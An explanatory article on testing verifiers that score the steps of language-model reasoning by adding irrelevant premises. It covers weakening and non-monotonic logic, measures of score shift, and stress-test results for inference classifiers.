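# Distractor and irrelevant premises in tests of reasoning-step verifiers

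## Reasoning steps, their premises and the verifiers that score them

A reasoning-step verifier is a computer system that takes premises and a conclusion and outputs a score for whether the conclusion follows. Researchers build these systems mostly to check the work of language models, which tend to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. A *step* is one inference in such a chain, with one or more premises and a single conclusion. One way to test a verifier is to add a *distractor*, a premise the step does not need, and see whether the score changes.

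### A step about mirrors

Two facts from school science make a small example:

- "a mirror is a kind of reflective object"
- "when a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected"

Together, the two premises give the conclusion that when a light wave hits a mirror, the mirror reflects it. Neither premise is enough by itself, since neither mentions both light and mirrors.

The example comes from *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), which explains the answers to school science questions by arranging steps like this one into trees. An entailment tree is a proof in ordinary sentences. Its leaves are given facts, its root is the statement to be proved, and every node above the leaves follows from its children, the nodes directly beneath it. The root therefore follows from the leaves, and *Natural Language Deduction through Search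 over Statement Compositions* (2022) defines the format by this property. In the mirror step, the two premises are the children, and the conclusion is an intermediate node that a step higher up uses as a premise.

Dalvi and colleagues write a tree as a line of text, with "&" for "and" and "->" for "entails". One of their short trees, about volcanoes, looks like this:

`sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot`

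Sentences 2 and 5 of the input lead to a new sentence, that eruptions block sunlight. Sentence 4 and the new sentence then lead to the hypothesis at the root. The mirror step has the same shape as the first half of that line. The numbering also shows that the input included sentences 1 and 3, which the tree never uses.

"Follows" has a looser meaning here than in formal logic. Dalvi and colleagues told their annotators to accept a conclusion that "a person would typically infer" from the premises. Most of their steps have two premises.

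The validity of a step is also separate from the truth of its premises. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe a solution that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and California's at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but they count the inference as correct because it follows from the two figures. *Entailer* (2022), a system that builds entailment trees, separately scores whether a statement is true and whether a set of premises entails it.

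### Three kinds of verifier

Inference classifiers grew out of natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model labels whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Most NLI examples have a single sentence on each side, but a reasoning step usually has several premises, so developers join them into one text. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) did this in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, where they further trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify steps as valid or invalid. Their classifier takes the premises in random order, together with the conclusion, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. For the mirror step, the input would be three sentences. The input does not include the question or any earlier steps.

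Yang and colleagues then combine the step scores into a score for the whole proof. Every leaf has a score of 1. Every other node u, with children v₁ to vₗ, gets

score(u) = min(score of the step that produces u, score(v₁), …, score(vₗ)).

The proof's score is the score of its root, so it equals the score of its weakest step. A distractor that lowers one step's score can therefore lower the score of the whole proof.

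The second kind of verifier is a general-purpose language model instructed to judge the reasoning. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used such a judge as their baseline. The model gets a maths problem and a solution divided into numbered steps, and returns a verdict on each step. The instructions can specify almost any output. The prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists flaws to look for, such as guessing, skipped steps, arithmetic errors and misused theorems, and instructs the model to identify the earliest flawed step with a short explanation. Outside mathematics, the verifier in *SAFE* (2026) takes a question, a set of text passages and the steps so far. It returns a verdict on the newest step, a diagnosis of what is wrong, and advice that the system writing the reasoning uses to revise the step. These judges often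 return only a yes or no, which makes them hard to test with distractors, because an added fact can make a "no" more likely without changing the verdict.

A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution. In the version that *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes, the problem and the solution up to step t go in, and the probability that step t is correct comes out. The training data are solutions labelled with the position of the first wrong step, since it can be unclear what "correct" means for a step that comes after an error. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) has the same input but gives the number another meaning:

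qₜ = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t).

This is a forecast of how the solution will end. It can differ from a judgment of whether the step is correct, because a true remark that leads nowhere is a correct step but may not raise the chance of a right answer, and may even lower it.

Some process reward models generate text as well as scores. One of the models in *ScalePRM* (2025) writes a rationale before each verdict, which makes it similar to a prompted judge. According to *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), developers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, guide a search through partial ones, and train the model that writes the solutions.

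Balcan and colleagues also give a formal definition that fits both a process reward model that scores step correctness and a prompted judge that checks one step at a time. A verifier is a function h that takes a problem x and a sequence of steps τ₁, …, τₗ. It outputs YES if the last step is a valid inference from x and the steps before it, *assuming those steps are correct*, and NO otherwise. Running h on τ₁, then on τ₁ and τ₂, and so on, locates the first error at the first NO. If an earlier step is wrong, the definition allows any output.

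A verifier can fail by accepting a wrong step (a soundness error) or by rejecting a correct one (a completeness error). Balcan and colleagues regard soundness errors as generally worse, because later steps build on whatever the verifier accepts, while a wrongly rejected step often only requires another attempt. A distractor could in principle cause either kind of error.

### Right answers that rest on wrong steps

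Checking only the final answer is much easier, at least when the correct answer is known. But a solution can reach the right answer through a guess, or through an error whose effect cancels out.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often right answers to hard physics questions come with a false step. They collected 237 solutions to 79 questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labelled whether each final answer was right and where the first false step, if any, occurred. The final answer was wrong in 83 solutions and right in 154, and 24 of the 154 (about 16%) contained a false step. Some of those errors may not have affected the answer, since the labelling rule marks the earliest false claim whether or not anything later depends on it.

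The same experiment gives a better reason to look at steps separately. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer in view. Seeing the answer raised the models' average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed) from 0.637 to 0.796. Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came on solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 0.299. The models showed no sign of improvement on solutions that had a right answer but a false step. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true answer, although the reasoning was word for word the same, so much of what looked like checking the argument was comparing two answers.

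A proof usually has no final answer to check, because the problem already states the conclusion. A solution can also fail when most of its steps are right. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of model-written solutions to difficult maths problems with human labels on every step, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Repairing the other 68 requires knowing which steps failed.

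### Most of the context is unneeded

An inference classifier gets only the premises that someone passes to it, so an unneeded premise, or distractor, is there because someone selected it by mistake or added it deliberately. Prompted judges and process reward models usually get the *full context*, meaning the whole problem and all the earlier steps, which normally includes premises that the step being scored doesn't need.

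*Hard2Verify* has 1,860 labelled steps in 200 solutions, or about nine per solution. At the ninth step, a verifier with full context has the problem statement and eight earlier steps in its input. If the ninth step adds the results of steps 4 and 8, the other six earlier steps are distractors for that addition.

Natural distractors are seldom irrelevant to the question. Jacovi and colleagues had annotators check the steps in their collection of model-written answers, and the annotators marked 98.6% as relevant to the question. A statement can be essential to the solution but unnecessary for a particular step. Natural distractors are harder than planted ones in one respect, because they share the step's subject, its names and often its numbers.

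Some systems try to cut the context down before checking a step. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes one that uses GPT-5 to find, for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps that serve as its premises, counting the question as step 0. Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as modules, each with its own stated premises, conclusion and short proof. The verifier then checks one module at a time, given any premises the module inherits from the surrounding section and the statements of the modules it relies on. The amount of text in each check stays about the same however long the proof is. They do this partly because of "context rot", the tendency of language models to do worse on a task as the input gets longer. A verifier might therefore do worse on a long context even if nothing in it were misleading.

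Any verifier can be tested on whether an unneeded premise changes its score and on whether it can identify which premises support the step. A system could pass the first test and fail the second. For example, the text that language models train on often states that mirrors reflect light, so a verifier might give the mirror conclusion a high score regardless of the premises. That score would stay the same if a distractor were added, but also if both premises were deleted.

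### Solvers and verifiers

The *solver* is the system that writes the reasoning. Yang and colleagues use separate models for the solver and the verifier. The solver proposes candidate steps, the verifier scores them, and a search procedure looks for the proof with the best overall score. In other set-ups, a single language model may act as both solver and verifier at different times.

Many experiments with distractors test solvers by adding an irrelevant fact to a problem and counting how many answers go wrong. A solver has to choose its facts, put them in order and write the conclusions, so the researcher cannot tell from a wrong answer which of these tasks it failed at. To test a verifier, the researcher holds the step fixed and changes only the premises around it.

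Skill at producing reasoning steps is a poor guide to skill at verifying them. Barkallah and colleagues cite earlier work in which Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate when it graded olympiad proofs. Jacovi and colleagues found that the two roles have different weaknesses. Among 1,002 answers from three models of 2022 and 2023, 77.3% contained a factual claim that the passages retrieved from Wikipedia didn't fully support, partly because of poor retrieval, while only 18.5% contained a logically wrong step. The verifiers had more trouble with logic. On a 0-to-100 measure that weights each class equally, the best scores were 88.4 for judging whether a passage supported a claim and 77.6 for judging whether a step followed from the question and the earlier steps. The inference classifier that scored 88.4 on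 the first task came last on the second, with 47.3.

Scores like these depend on human labels, and people often disagree about how to label steps. Yeadon and colleagues compared their physicists' labels with those from a debate between two language models. In the cases where both sets of labels included a first false step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. A distractor test depends less on such labels because it compares a verifier's scores on two almost identical inputs.

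## How an added premise should change a step's score

Suppose someone adds a third premise to the mirror step, "a mirror can hang on a wall". In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, the conclusion still follows. Logicians call the rule behind this *weakening*. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substructural Logics*, it is

```
  X ⊢ A
----------
 X, Y ⊢ A
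```

The symbol ⊢ means that the premises on its left prove the conclusion on its right, and the horizontal line means "therefore". If A follows from the premises X, it also follows from X and Y together, whatever Y is.

The rule holds because a valid argument has no counterexample, meaning no situation in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. An extra premise can rule out situations but can't add new ones, so it can't create a counterexample. A verifier that scores the mirror step 0.95 should therefore still score it about 0.95 with the wall premise added.

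Weakening guarantees only that a valid step stays valid when a premise is added. An added premise can also make an invalid step valid, and the score should then go up. This happens when a step has only one of the two original mirror premises and the other is added. A distractor test on invalid steps therefore has to use added premises that leave the steps invalid.

*Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses this property to test solvers. It adds one, two or four irrelevant sentences to logic problems, on the grounds that deductive reasoning must give the same answer with or without them. The same requirement applies to a verifier that checks deductive steps.

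### Conclusions that a new fact can undo

A looser standard applies to many of the steps that verifiers check, including those in Dalvi and colleagues' entailment trees, and to the examples in natural language inference. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) quotes an early definition from a 2005 paper, by which a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true".

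By that standard, "Tweety is a bird" entails that Tweety flies. If someone then adds "Tweety is a penguin", the conclusion no longer follows, even though the first premise is still true. Inferences like this are *defeasible*, and logics that allow for them are non-monotonic. Weakening fails because a reader of "Tweety is a bird" thinks only of ordinary birds, and the added premise makes the reader think of an exception instead.

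Rudinger and colleagues built a dataset of such cases. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis and an *update*, a new sentence consistent with the premise. Crowd workers wrote the updates. A weakener is an update that would make the hypothesis seem less likely to a person who learns it, and a strengthener is one that would make it seem more likely. In one item, the premise is that an old man is crafting something in his workshop, the hypothesis is that he is working, and the weakener is that he is wearing pajamas and chuckling. A researcher looking for an irrelevant fact could easily have picked that weakener, and would then have counted a justified fall in the score as an error.

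A distractor test on everyday steps therefore needs some account of which additions are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes two weaker replacements for the classical rule:

- *Cautious Monotony*: adding something that already follows from the premises doesn't remove any conclusion.
- *Rational Monotony*: adding something doesn't remove any conclusion, provided that its negation doesn't follow from the premises.

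Rational Monotony covers far more cases. Nothing about being a bird suggests that Tweety isn't female, so adding "Tweety is female" shouldn't change the conclusion about flying. The penguin premise doesn't break the rule, as long as "Tweety is a bird" already supports the default conclusion that Tweety is not a penguin. But Rational Monotony is controversial, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker published a counterexample to it in 1994. Cautious Monotony is a safer guide, though it allows only distractors that repeat or spell out what the premises already contain. For the mirror step, one such distractor is "some reflective objects are mirrors."

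Even simple cases can be hard to settle. Suppose the step is "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety has wings", and the added premise is again that Tweety is a penguin. Most people would still accept the conclusion, but some non-monotonic logics no longer support it, because they treat a bird that is exceptional in one respect as exceptional in every respect. Logicians call this the drowning problem. The expected score for an everyday step therefore has to come from people's judgments about the particular addition, not from a general rule as it does for a proof.

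### When the new premise contradicts an old one

Now suppose the added premise is "a mirror is not a reflective object", while the original premise that it is one stays in place. Weakening still applies, so in classical logic the conclusion about mirrors still follows. Every other conclusion follows too, because no situation makes both premises true and so none can be a counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), a logic is *explosive* if A and not-A together entail any B, and classical logic is explosive.

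The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave an argument for explosion that uses only familiar rules. Applied to mirrors, it goes like this:

1. A mirror is reflective, and a mirror is not reflective.
2. So a mirror is reflective.
3. So either a mirror is reflective or Paris is in Spain.
4. By line 1, a mirror is not reflective.
5. So Paris is in Spain.

Relevance logicians object that the premise has nothing to do with the conclusion. They require the premises and conclusion of a valid inference to share at least some content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic*. Most of them block Lewis's argument at line 5 by rejecting the rule that infers B from "A or B" and "not A". People use this rule all the time, so rejecting it is a serious drawback, and the rejection remains one of the most disputed parts of relevance logic.

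Relevance logicians also reject weakening itself. They read "A follows from X and Y" as a claim that A depends on X and Y together, which is false if Y is idle. Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed a proof system that keeps track of this with index numbers. Each premise gets a number, and each derived line carries the numbers of the premises that went into it. With the wall premise added, the mirror step would look like this:

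| Line | Statement | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a mirror is a reflective object | {1} |
| 2 | a light wave that hits a reflective object will be reflected | {2} |
| 3 | a mirror can hang on a wall | {3} |
| 4 | a light wave that hits a mirror will be reflected | {1, 2} |

The number 3 is missing from the last line, so the wall premise doesn't count as a premise of the conclusion at all.

Which of these two logics is appropriate depends on the verifier's job. If its score is supposed to measure whether the conclusion follows, weakening is the right standard for deductive steps, and adding the wall premise should not lower the score. If the verifier also has to identify which premises support the step, its output should look like the index {1, 2}. A low score for a step with an unused premise is a mistake under the first standard, but it may be correct under instructions that require every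 premise to be relevant, as some annotators' rating scales do. Testers have to decide which job the verifier has before they call a change in its score an error.

There is no agreed score for a step when the added premise contradicts an existing one. Under classical logic, the mirror step would be valid, but so would every other step. One non-monotonic approach accepts only what follows from each of the largest consistent subsets of the premises. Here, one such subset contains "a mirror is a reflective object" and the other contains its negation, while both include the premise about light. The conclusion follows from only one of them, so a cautious reasoner would drop it, and I think most people would too. Researchers mostly avoid the problem by excluding contradictions. Rudinger and colleagues told their workers not to contradict the premise, and *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing how reliably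 language models reason, adds only irrelevant, non-contradictory premises. A contradictory addition is better treated as a misleading premise, with its own expected result.

### The premises a step needs

A *supporting set* is a smallest set of premises from which the conclusion follows. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define it with two conditions, which they use to link the steps of maths solutions to their premises. Let F(c | P) be 1 if one can verify the conclusion c from the premises P alone, and 0 otherwise. Then P is a supporting set for c if

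- F(c | P) = 1 (verifiability), and
- F(c | P − p) = 0 for every premise p in P (minimality),

where P − p is the set P without p. The two original mirror premises meet both conditions. With the wall premise added, the set meets the first condition but not the second.

The minimality condition removes only one premise at a time, but for deductive steps that is enough to rule out any smaller sufficient subset of P. If such a subset existed, one could put back all the missing premises except one, and the conclusion would still follow, because adding premises never invalidates a deduction (the weakening rule). The condition forbids this. The argument fails for defeasible steps because putting a premise back can undo the conclusion.

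A step can have more than one supporting set. If the input also contains "mirrors are reflective", which restates the first mirror premise, the step loses its support only if both versions are deleted. Such restatements are common in long solutions, where the solver often repeats a fact from the problem in its own words. It is therefore correct for a verifier's score to stay high after one copy is deleted.

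The unneeded premises are of two kinds. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) call a premise *irrelevant* if, on its own, it makes no difference to how well the conclusion is supported, and *redundant* if it makes no difference once the other premises are present. The wall premise is irrelevant to the conclusion about light. "Mirrors are reflective" is relevant, but redundant next to the original premises. Relevance also comes in degrees. In one of their examples, "the earth has oxygen" is slightly relevant to whether birds can fly, since birds breathe oxygen, but much less relevant than "birds have wings".

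Weir and colleagues add that an irrelevant premise is by definition also redundant, but their definitions, taken literally, don't guarantee this. For example, the conclusion that Ann's door code is 4417 follows from the premises "Ann's door code is the same as Bob's" and "Bob's door code is 4417". Neither premise supports the conclusion by itself, so testing each in isolation would class both as irrelevant, yet the step needs both. The simplest repair is to call a premise irrelevant only if it makes no difference either by itself or alongside the others.

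### Measuring the change

Let v(P) be the score that a verifier gives to a conclusion when its input contains the premises P, and let d be a distractor. The score shift is

score shift = v(P + d) − v(P).

The ideal shift is zero for both valid and invalid steps, provided that d really is a distractor for both. The two kinds of step need separate averages because a negative shift on valid steps leads the verifier to reject correct reasoning, while a positive shift on invalid steps leads it to accept errors. If a verifier became less certain about everything, shifting by −0.2 on valid steps and +0.2 on invalid ones, a single average over equal numbers of each would be zero. Shifts can also cancel within each group, so the average absolute shift is worth reporting too.

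For prompted judges that return only a yes or no, the corresponding measure is

rate of changed verdicts = (steps whose verdict differs with and without d) / (all steps tested).

One can also calculate this rate for numerical scores by treating any score of, say, at least 0.5 as a yes. This is a cruder measure, since it counts a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 but not one from 0.95 to 0.55. Language models can give different verdicts on two runs with the same input, so the rate should be compared with how often the verdict changes when the same input is run again.

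A verdict can be stable and still be wrong. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment on solvers, measures how often models' answers to logical questions change with the wording, and treats this as independent of whether the answers are correct. It found no evidence that the models behaved differently across the wordings it tried, but none of them was very good at the questions.

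The remaining two measures check that the score falls when it should. For a premise p in the supporting set,

removal drop = v(P) − v(P − p)

replacement drop = v(P) − v(P − p + d).

If no other premise can take p's place, both drops should be large, since the step is invalid without p. The replacement drop has the advantage of keeping the number of premises the same.

All of these measures compare outputs on related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct score for either input. Software engineers use the same idea, which they call metamorphic testing, when they have no independent source of right answers. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the idea's use in language-model research to their method. The tester still has to know how the two inputs relate, which here means knowing which premises the step needs.

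### Three verifiers and one mirror

A distractor test must do more than insert a distractor, as an example with invented scores shows. The conclusion is "when a light wave hits a mirror, the light wave will be reflected", and the distractor is the premise about the wall.

The first column of scores comes from a verifier that uses its premises. The next verifier ignores them and gives the conclusion 0.90 because it sounds true. The last verifier's score is the share of the conclusion's five main words (light, wave, hits, mirror, reflected) that appear anywhere in the premises.

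| Premises in the input | Does the conclusion follow? | Reads premises | Ignores premises | Counts words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mirror premise + light premise | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| mirror premise + light premise + wall premise | yes | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| light premise | no | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| light premise + wall premise | no | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the rows gives the four measures:

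| Measure | Ideal | Reads premises | Ignores premises | Counts words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score shift, valid step | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Score shift, invalid step | 0 | +0.03 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Removal drop | large | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Replacement drop | large | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier that ignores its premises gets a perfect result on both score shifts, better than the verifier that works properly. With a threshold of 0.5, adding the wall premise doesn't change any of the three verifiers' verdicts. Only the drops reveal that the first verifier ignores its premises, so a test that inserts distractors should also remove a needed premise or replace it with a distractor.

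Here, replacing a premise reveals a flaw that removing it can miss. Removing the mirror premise lowers the word-counting verifier's score by 0.20, but only because "mirror" is no longer in the input. This drop could be mistaken for weak evidence that the verifier responds to the premise's meaning. Replacing the mirror premise with the wall premise restores the word, and the score returns to 1.00 although the step is still invalid. A replacement should therefore share words with the premise it replaces.

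Reliance on word overlap is a realistic weakness. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 errors by one of the best inference classifiers of the time and attributed 29% of them to word overlap. In these errors, the classifier predicted entailment when the two sentences shared many words, even if they were unrelated, and neutral when they shared very few.

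*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested four language models as inference classifiers by replacing the premise in all 279 of its sentence pairs with the same true but unrelated statement, "Right adjoints preserve limits". The models labelled essentially every pair as neutral, which is correct. This rules out that they ignore the premise entirely. It is weaker evidence that they do more than count shared words, because the replacement statement probably shares few words with most of the conclusions.

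Rudinger and colleagues got a different result when they removed the premise from the input of a version of RoBERTa trained to label updates as weakeners or strengtheners. On the part of the dataset with image captions as premises, the classifier's accuracy was 81.6% with the premise and 79.7% without it, compared with 83.6% for people. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis and the update already contained most of the necessary information, so the small drop doesn't prove that the classifier neglected a premise it needed.

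The closest real parallel to the premise-ignoring verifier comes from Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*. They gave 12 language models, the newest from 2024, a pair of premises and a conclusion, followed by additional information. The models had to judge whether the addition made the conclusion more likely, less likely or neither. In one item the premises are "Cats sleep in trees" and "A Wumox is a cat", and the conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. An invented animal keeps the models from relying on what they know about it. The additions include:

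- "Leopards are cats. Leopards sleep in trees." (more likely)
- "Cheetahs are cats. Cheetahs do not sleep in trees." (less likely)
- "Dogs are not cats. Dogs do not sleep in trees." (no impact)
- "Cats sleep in beds." (no impact)

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were right every time on additions like the one about dogs, but about 1% of the time on additions like the one about leopards. Both models had a strong bias towards "no impact", which they chose for about 60% of all items, so their perfect score on the irrelevant additions is weak evidence that they could recognise irrelevance. They still noticed most of the weakening additions, so they weren't ignoring the new information altogether. Llama 3 and Starling had the reverse bias, and were almost always right on additions like the leopard one and almost never on additions like the dog one.

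### Ruling out other causes

A distractor can shift the score for reasons other than its content, most obviously because it makes the input longer. One control is to add a sentence of similar length with no new content, such as a tautology or a copy of an existing premise (one of the changes *LGMT* makes). If the distractor lowers the score by 0.10 and a copied premise lowers it by 0.08, the distractor's content probably accounts for only about 0.02.

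The distractor's position also matters. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* puts all its irrelevant sentences at the beginning, because a sentence in the middle can break a reference. In "Ann has five apples. She gives two away", inserting "Beth has three pears" between the two sentences makes it unclear who "she" is, so the original inference may no longer hold. But if the distractor always comes first, a verifier that is less sensitive to the beginning of its input will look robust. A better control is to rewrite each premise so that it makes sense by itself, and then try the distractor in every position. Shuffling the original premises without a distractor measures the effect of order alone.

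Format is harder to hold constant. A distractor may change the numbering of the premises or stand out by its style, as an encyclopedia sentence about the distance between two towns would in a list of facts about light. Matching the distractor's wording and layout to the other premises prevents most of these problems. *LGMT* also makes two changes that can serve as controls. One joins two premises with "and" and adds the result to the list, and the other splits a joined premise and adds the two parts. Both change the number and form of the premises without changing the information they contain. Negation needs matching too, because for most of the models that Allaway and McKeown tested, additions containing the word "not" were associated with more "less likely" answers.

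The distractor may also support or defeat the conclusion by accident. "A mirror is shiny" is harmless when both original premises are present. If the mirror premise is missing, though, it nearly fills the gap, because shiny things tend to be reflective, and a higher score would be reasonable. For a distractor that has to work on valid and invalid versions of a step, the condition is

Adding a distractor premise d should not change the verifier's score F for a step c, so F(c | S + d) = F(c | S) for every subset S of the supporting set P, including the empty set and P itself.

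The mirror step has four such subsets, so a person can check them all. A redundant distractor, such as "mirrors are reflective", passes when S is the whole set but fails when the original mirror premise is missing from S, so it is suitable only for valid steps that have all their premises.

For everyday inferences, the effect of an added premise has to be checked by asking people, and their answers don't always match the intended label. Rudinger and colleagues had three workers rate each update on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". In the image-caption part of the dataset, the raters classed 77.2% of the intended weakeners as weakeners and 8.9% as strengtheners, and they reached no agreement on 12.9%. A distractor should get the neutral rating in the middle of this scale. Allaway and McKeown's items include "Koalas are not cats. Koalas sleep in trees", which many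 people would consider irrelevant to the step about cats. The dataset labels it as strengthening, on the theory that more varied evidence makes a stronger argument, but the human annotators agreed on only 50% of items of this type.

Background knowledge complicates removal tests. Nearly everyone knows that mirrors are reflective, so a person who reads only the premise about light might still accept the conclusion, and a verifier could reasonably do the same. Invented words help avoid this problem. If the premises are "a wumox is a kind of reflective object" and the usual one about light, then without the first premise nobody can tell what light does when it hits a wumox. Invented words also remove the advantage of a verifier that scores conclusions by how familiar they sound. The choice of words can change results considerably. Allaway and McKeown wrote most of their additions in two versions,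 one with real animals and one with invented ones. On single-step weakening items, GPT-4's accuracy was 34 percentage points higher with the invented animals.

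## Empty clauses and long passages added to an inference classifier's premise

In 2018, Naik and colleagues tested inference classifiers by adding a tautology, a statement that is true in every situation, to each premise. Their test pairs came from MultiNLI, a large dataset in which each item has a premise and a hypothesis (the field's name for the conclusion). They appended "and true is true" five times to every premise, which added twenty words but no evidence about the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise before the padding was "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and the hypothesis was "The country's history has been turbulent".

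Two more tests left the premise unchanged and added one clause to the hypothesis. One test added "and true is true", and the other added "and false is not true", which introduces the word "not".

Adding a tautology to the premise or the hypothesis can't change the correct label. If p is the premise, "p and true is true" holds in exactly the situations where p holds, so it entails, contradicts and leaves open the same hypotheses. Tautologies are therefore safer to add than ordinary distractors, which can accidentally make an invalid step valid.

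The score for a tautology a is

Adv(a) = (1/|D|) Σ 1{f(p, h, a) = c},

where D is the set of test pairs, f(p, h, a) is the classifier's label for a pair padded with a, and c is the right label. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. This is ordinary accuracy on padded pairs, so it can understate the number of changed verdicts: an error that the padding happens to correct cancels out a right answer that it spoils.

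### What the padding cost in 2018

Naik and colleagues tested four strong classifiers of the time and two simple baselines. All six were sentence encoders, which compress each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before comparing the two. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on test pairs from the same genres as the training data, with the baselines in the last two rows. Guessing would give 33%.

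| Classifier | No padding | Premise padded | Hypothesis padded | Hypothesis padded, with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 48.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| Chen and others | 73.7 | 63.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 48.6 | 53.7 | 49.5 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 58.7 | 50.0 | 46.8 |
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 49.7 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Bag of words | 63.5 | 48.0 | 53.6 | 43.7 |

Padding the premise lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. The classifier that was most accurate on clean pairs dropped by 26 points and the second most accurate by only 10, so accuracy on clean pairs did not predict robustness to padding.

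To check whether the padding also confused people, Naik and colleagues had three annotators label padded pairs. The labels agreed with the original ones 85% of the time when the premise was padded and 91% when the hypothesis was padded with "and true is true". The 85% is similar to the agreement on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so the padding probably didn't confuse people much.

Most of the classifiers' new errors were false "neutral" labels. With the padded premise, these rose from 39% to 76% of the BiLSTM's errors, and their share also rose for the other five classifiers. Naik and colleagues attribute this to the padding diluting the word overlap on which the classifiers relied. Even the "not" mostly produced false neutrals, although one would expect false contradictions. A step verifier that labels an entailed pair neutral rejects a correct step. Labelling a contradiction neutral does no harm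 if the verifier only has to decide whether the conclusion follows, so the accuracies above somewhat overstate the damage to a verifier.

Training on padded examples taught the BiLSTM to ignore only the phrase used in training. Naik and colleagues retrained it with a padded copy of every training pair, using "and false is not true", and its accuracy on that test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. When they switched the tautology to "green is not red", accuracy fell to 49.0%. The Nie and Bansal classifier did worse, because retraining also lowered its accuracy on clean pairs.

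### Padded premises and padded conclusions

Only padding the premise is a distractor test in the sense used here, because padding the hypothesis changes the claim the classifier has to check. The new claim is logically equivalent to the old one but has an extra part that is not in the premise, and a classifier trained to look for support for every part of a claim might reasonably give it a lower score.

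The difference hardly showed in 2018, when both kinds of padding did similar damage. It became large two years later. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, repeated the tests on three transformers, networks that relate each word of the input directly to every other word:

| Classifier | No padding | Premise padded | Hypothesis padded | Hypothesis padded, with "not" |
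|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 87.5 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 87.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 83.7 | 61.2 | 57.3 |

Padding the premise now lowered scores by two or three points, while padding the hypothesis still lowered them by 18 to 31. When the hypothesis was padded with "and true is true", the errors from BERT and XLNet were mostly entailed pairs labeled neutral, whereas RoBERTa's were mostly neutral pairs labeled entailed.

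Aspillaga and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the classifiers tolerated padded premises because they ignored premises entirely. When they deleted the premises, all three classifiers fell to about 35% accuracy, the same as always choosing the most common label. They also varied the number of tautologies from one to five. XLNet's accuracy barely changed when the tautologies were added to the premise. Adding one to the hypothesis lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but further repetitions restored most of the loss, a pattern that is hard to explain with any simple account based on length or shared words.

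These results are dated, but the method is still used. *ESNLIR* (Rodríguez, Perez and Manrique, 2025) translated the tautologies into Spanish to test classifiers of the same family. The more serious limitation is that "true is true" is easy to recognise as filler because, unlike most real distractors, it is unrelated to the topic.

### Longer and more natural premises

MultiNLI premises average 22 words, so even the five tautologies only about doubled their length. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) tested much longer premises on a version of RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI. They turned reading-comprehension questions into inference problems, with the whole passage as the premise and each answer option, rewritten as a statement, as a hypothesis. Accuracy dropped sharply once the passage passed 150 words. For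 checking summaries against news articles, the sharp drop came after about 200 words. On one set of articles averaging 546 words, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 51.9%, where chance is 50%.

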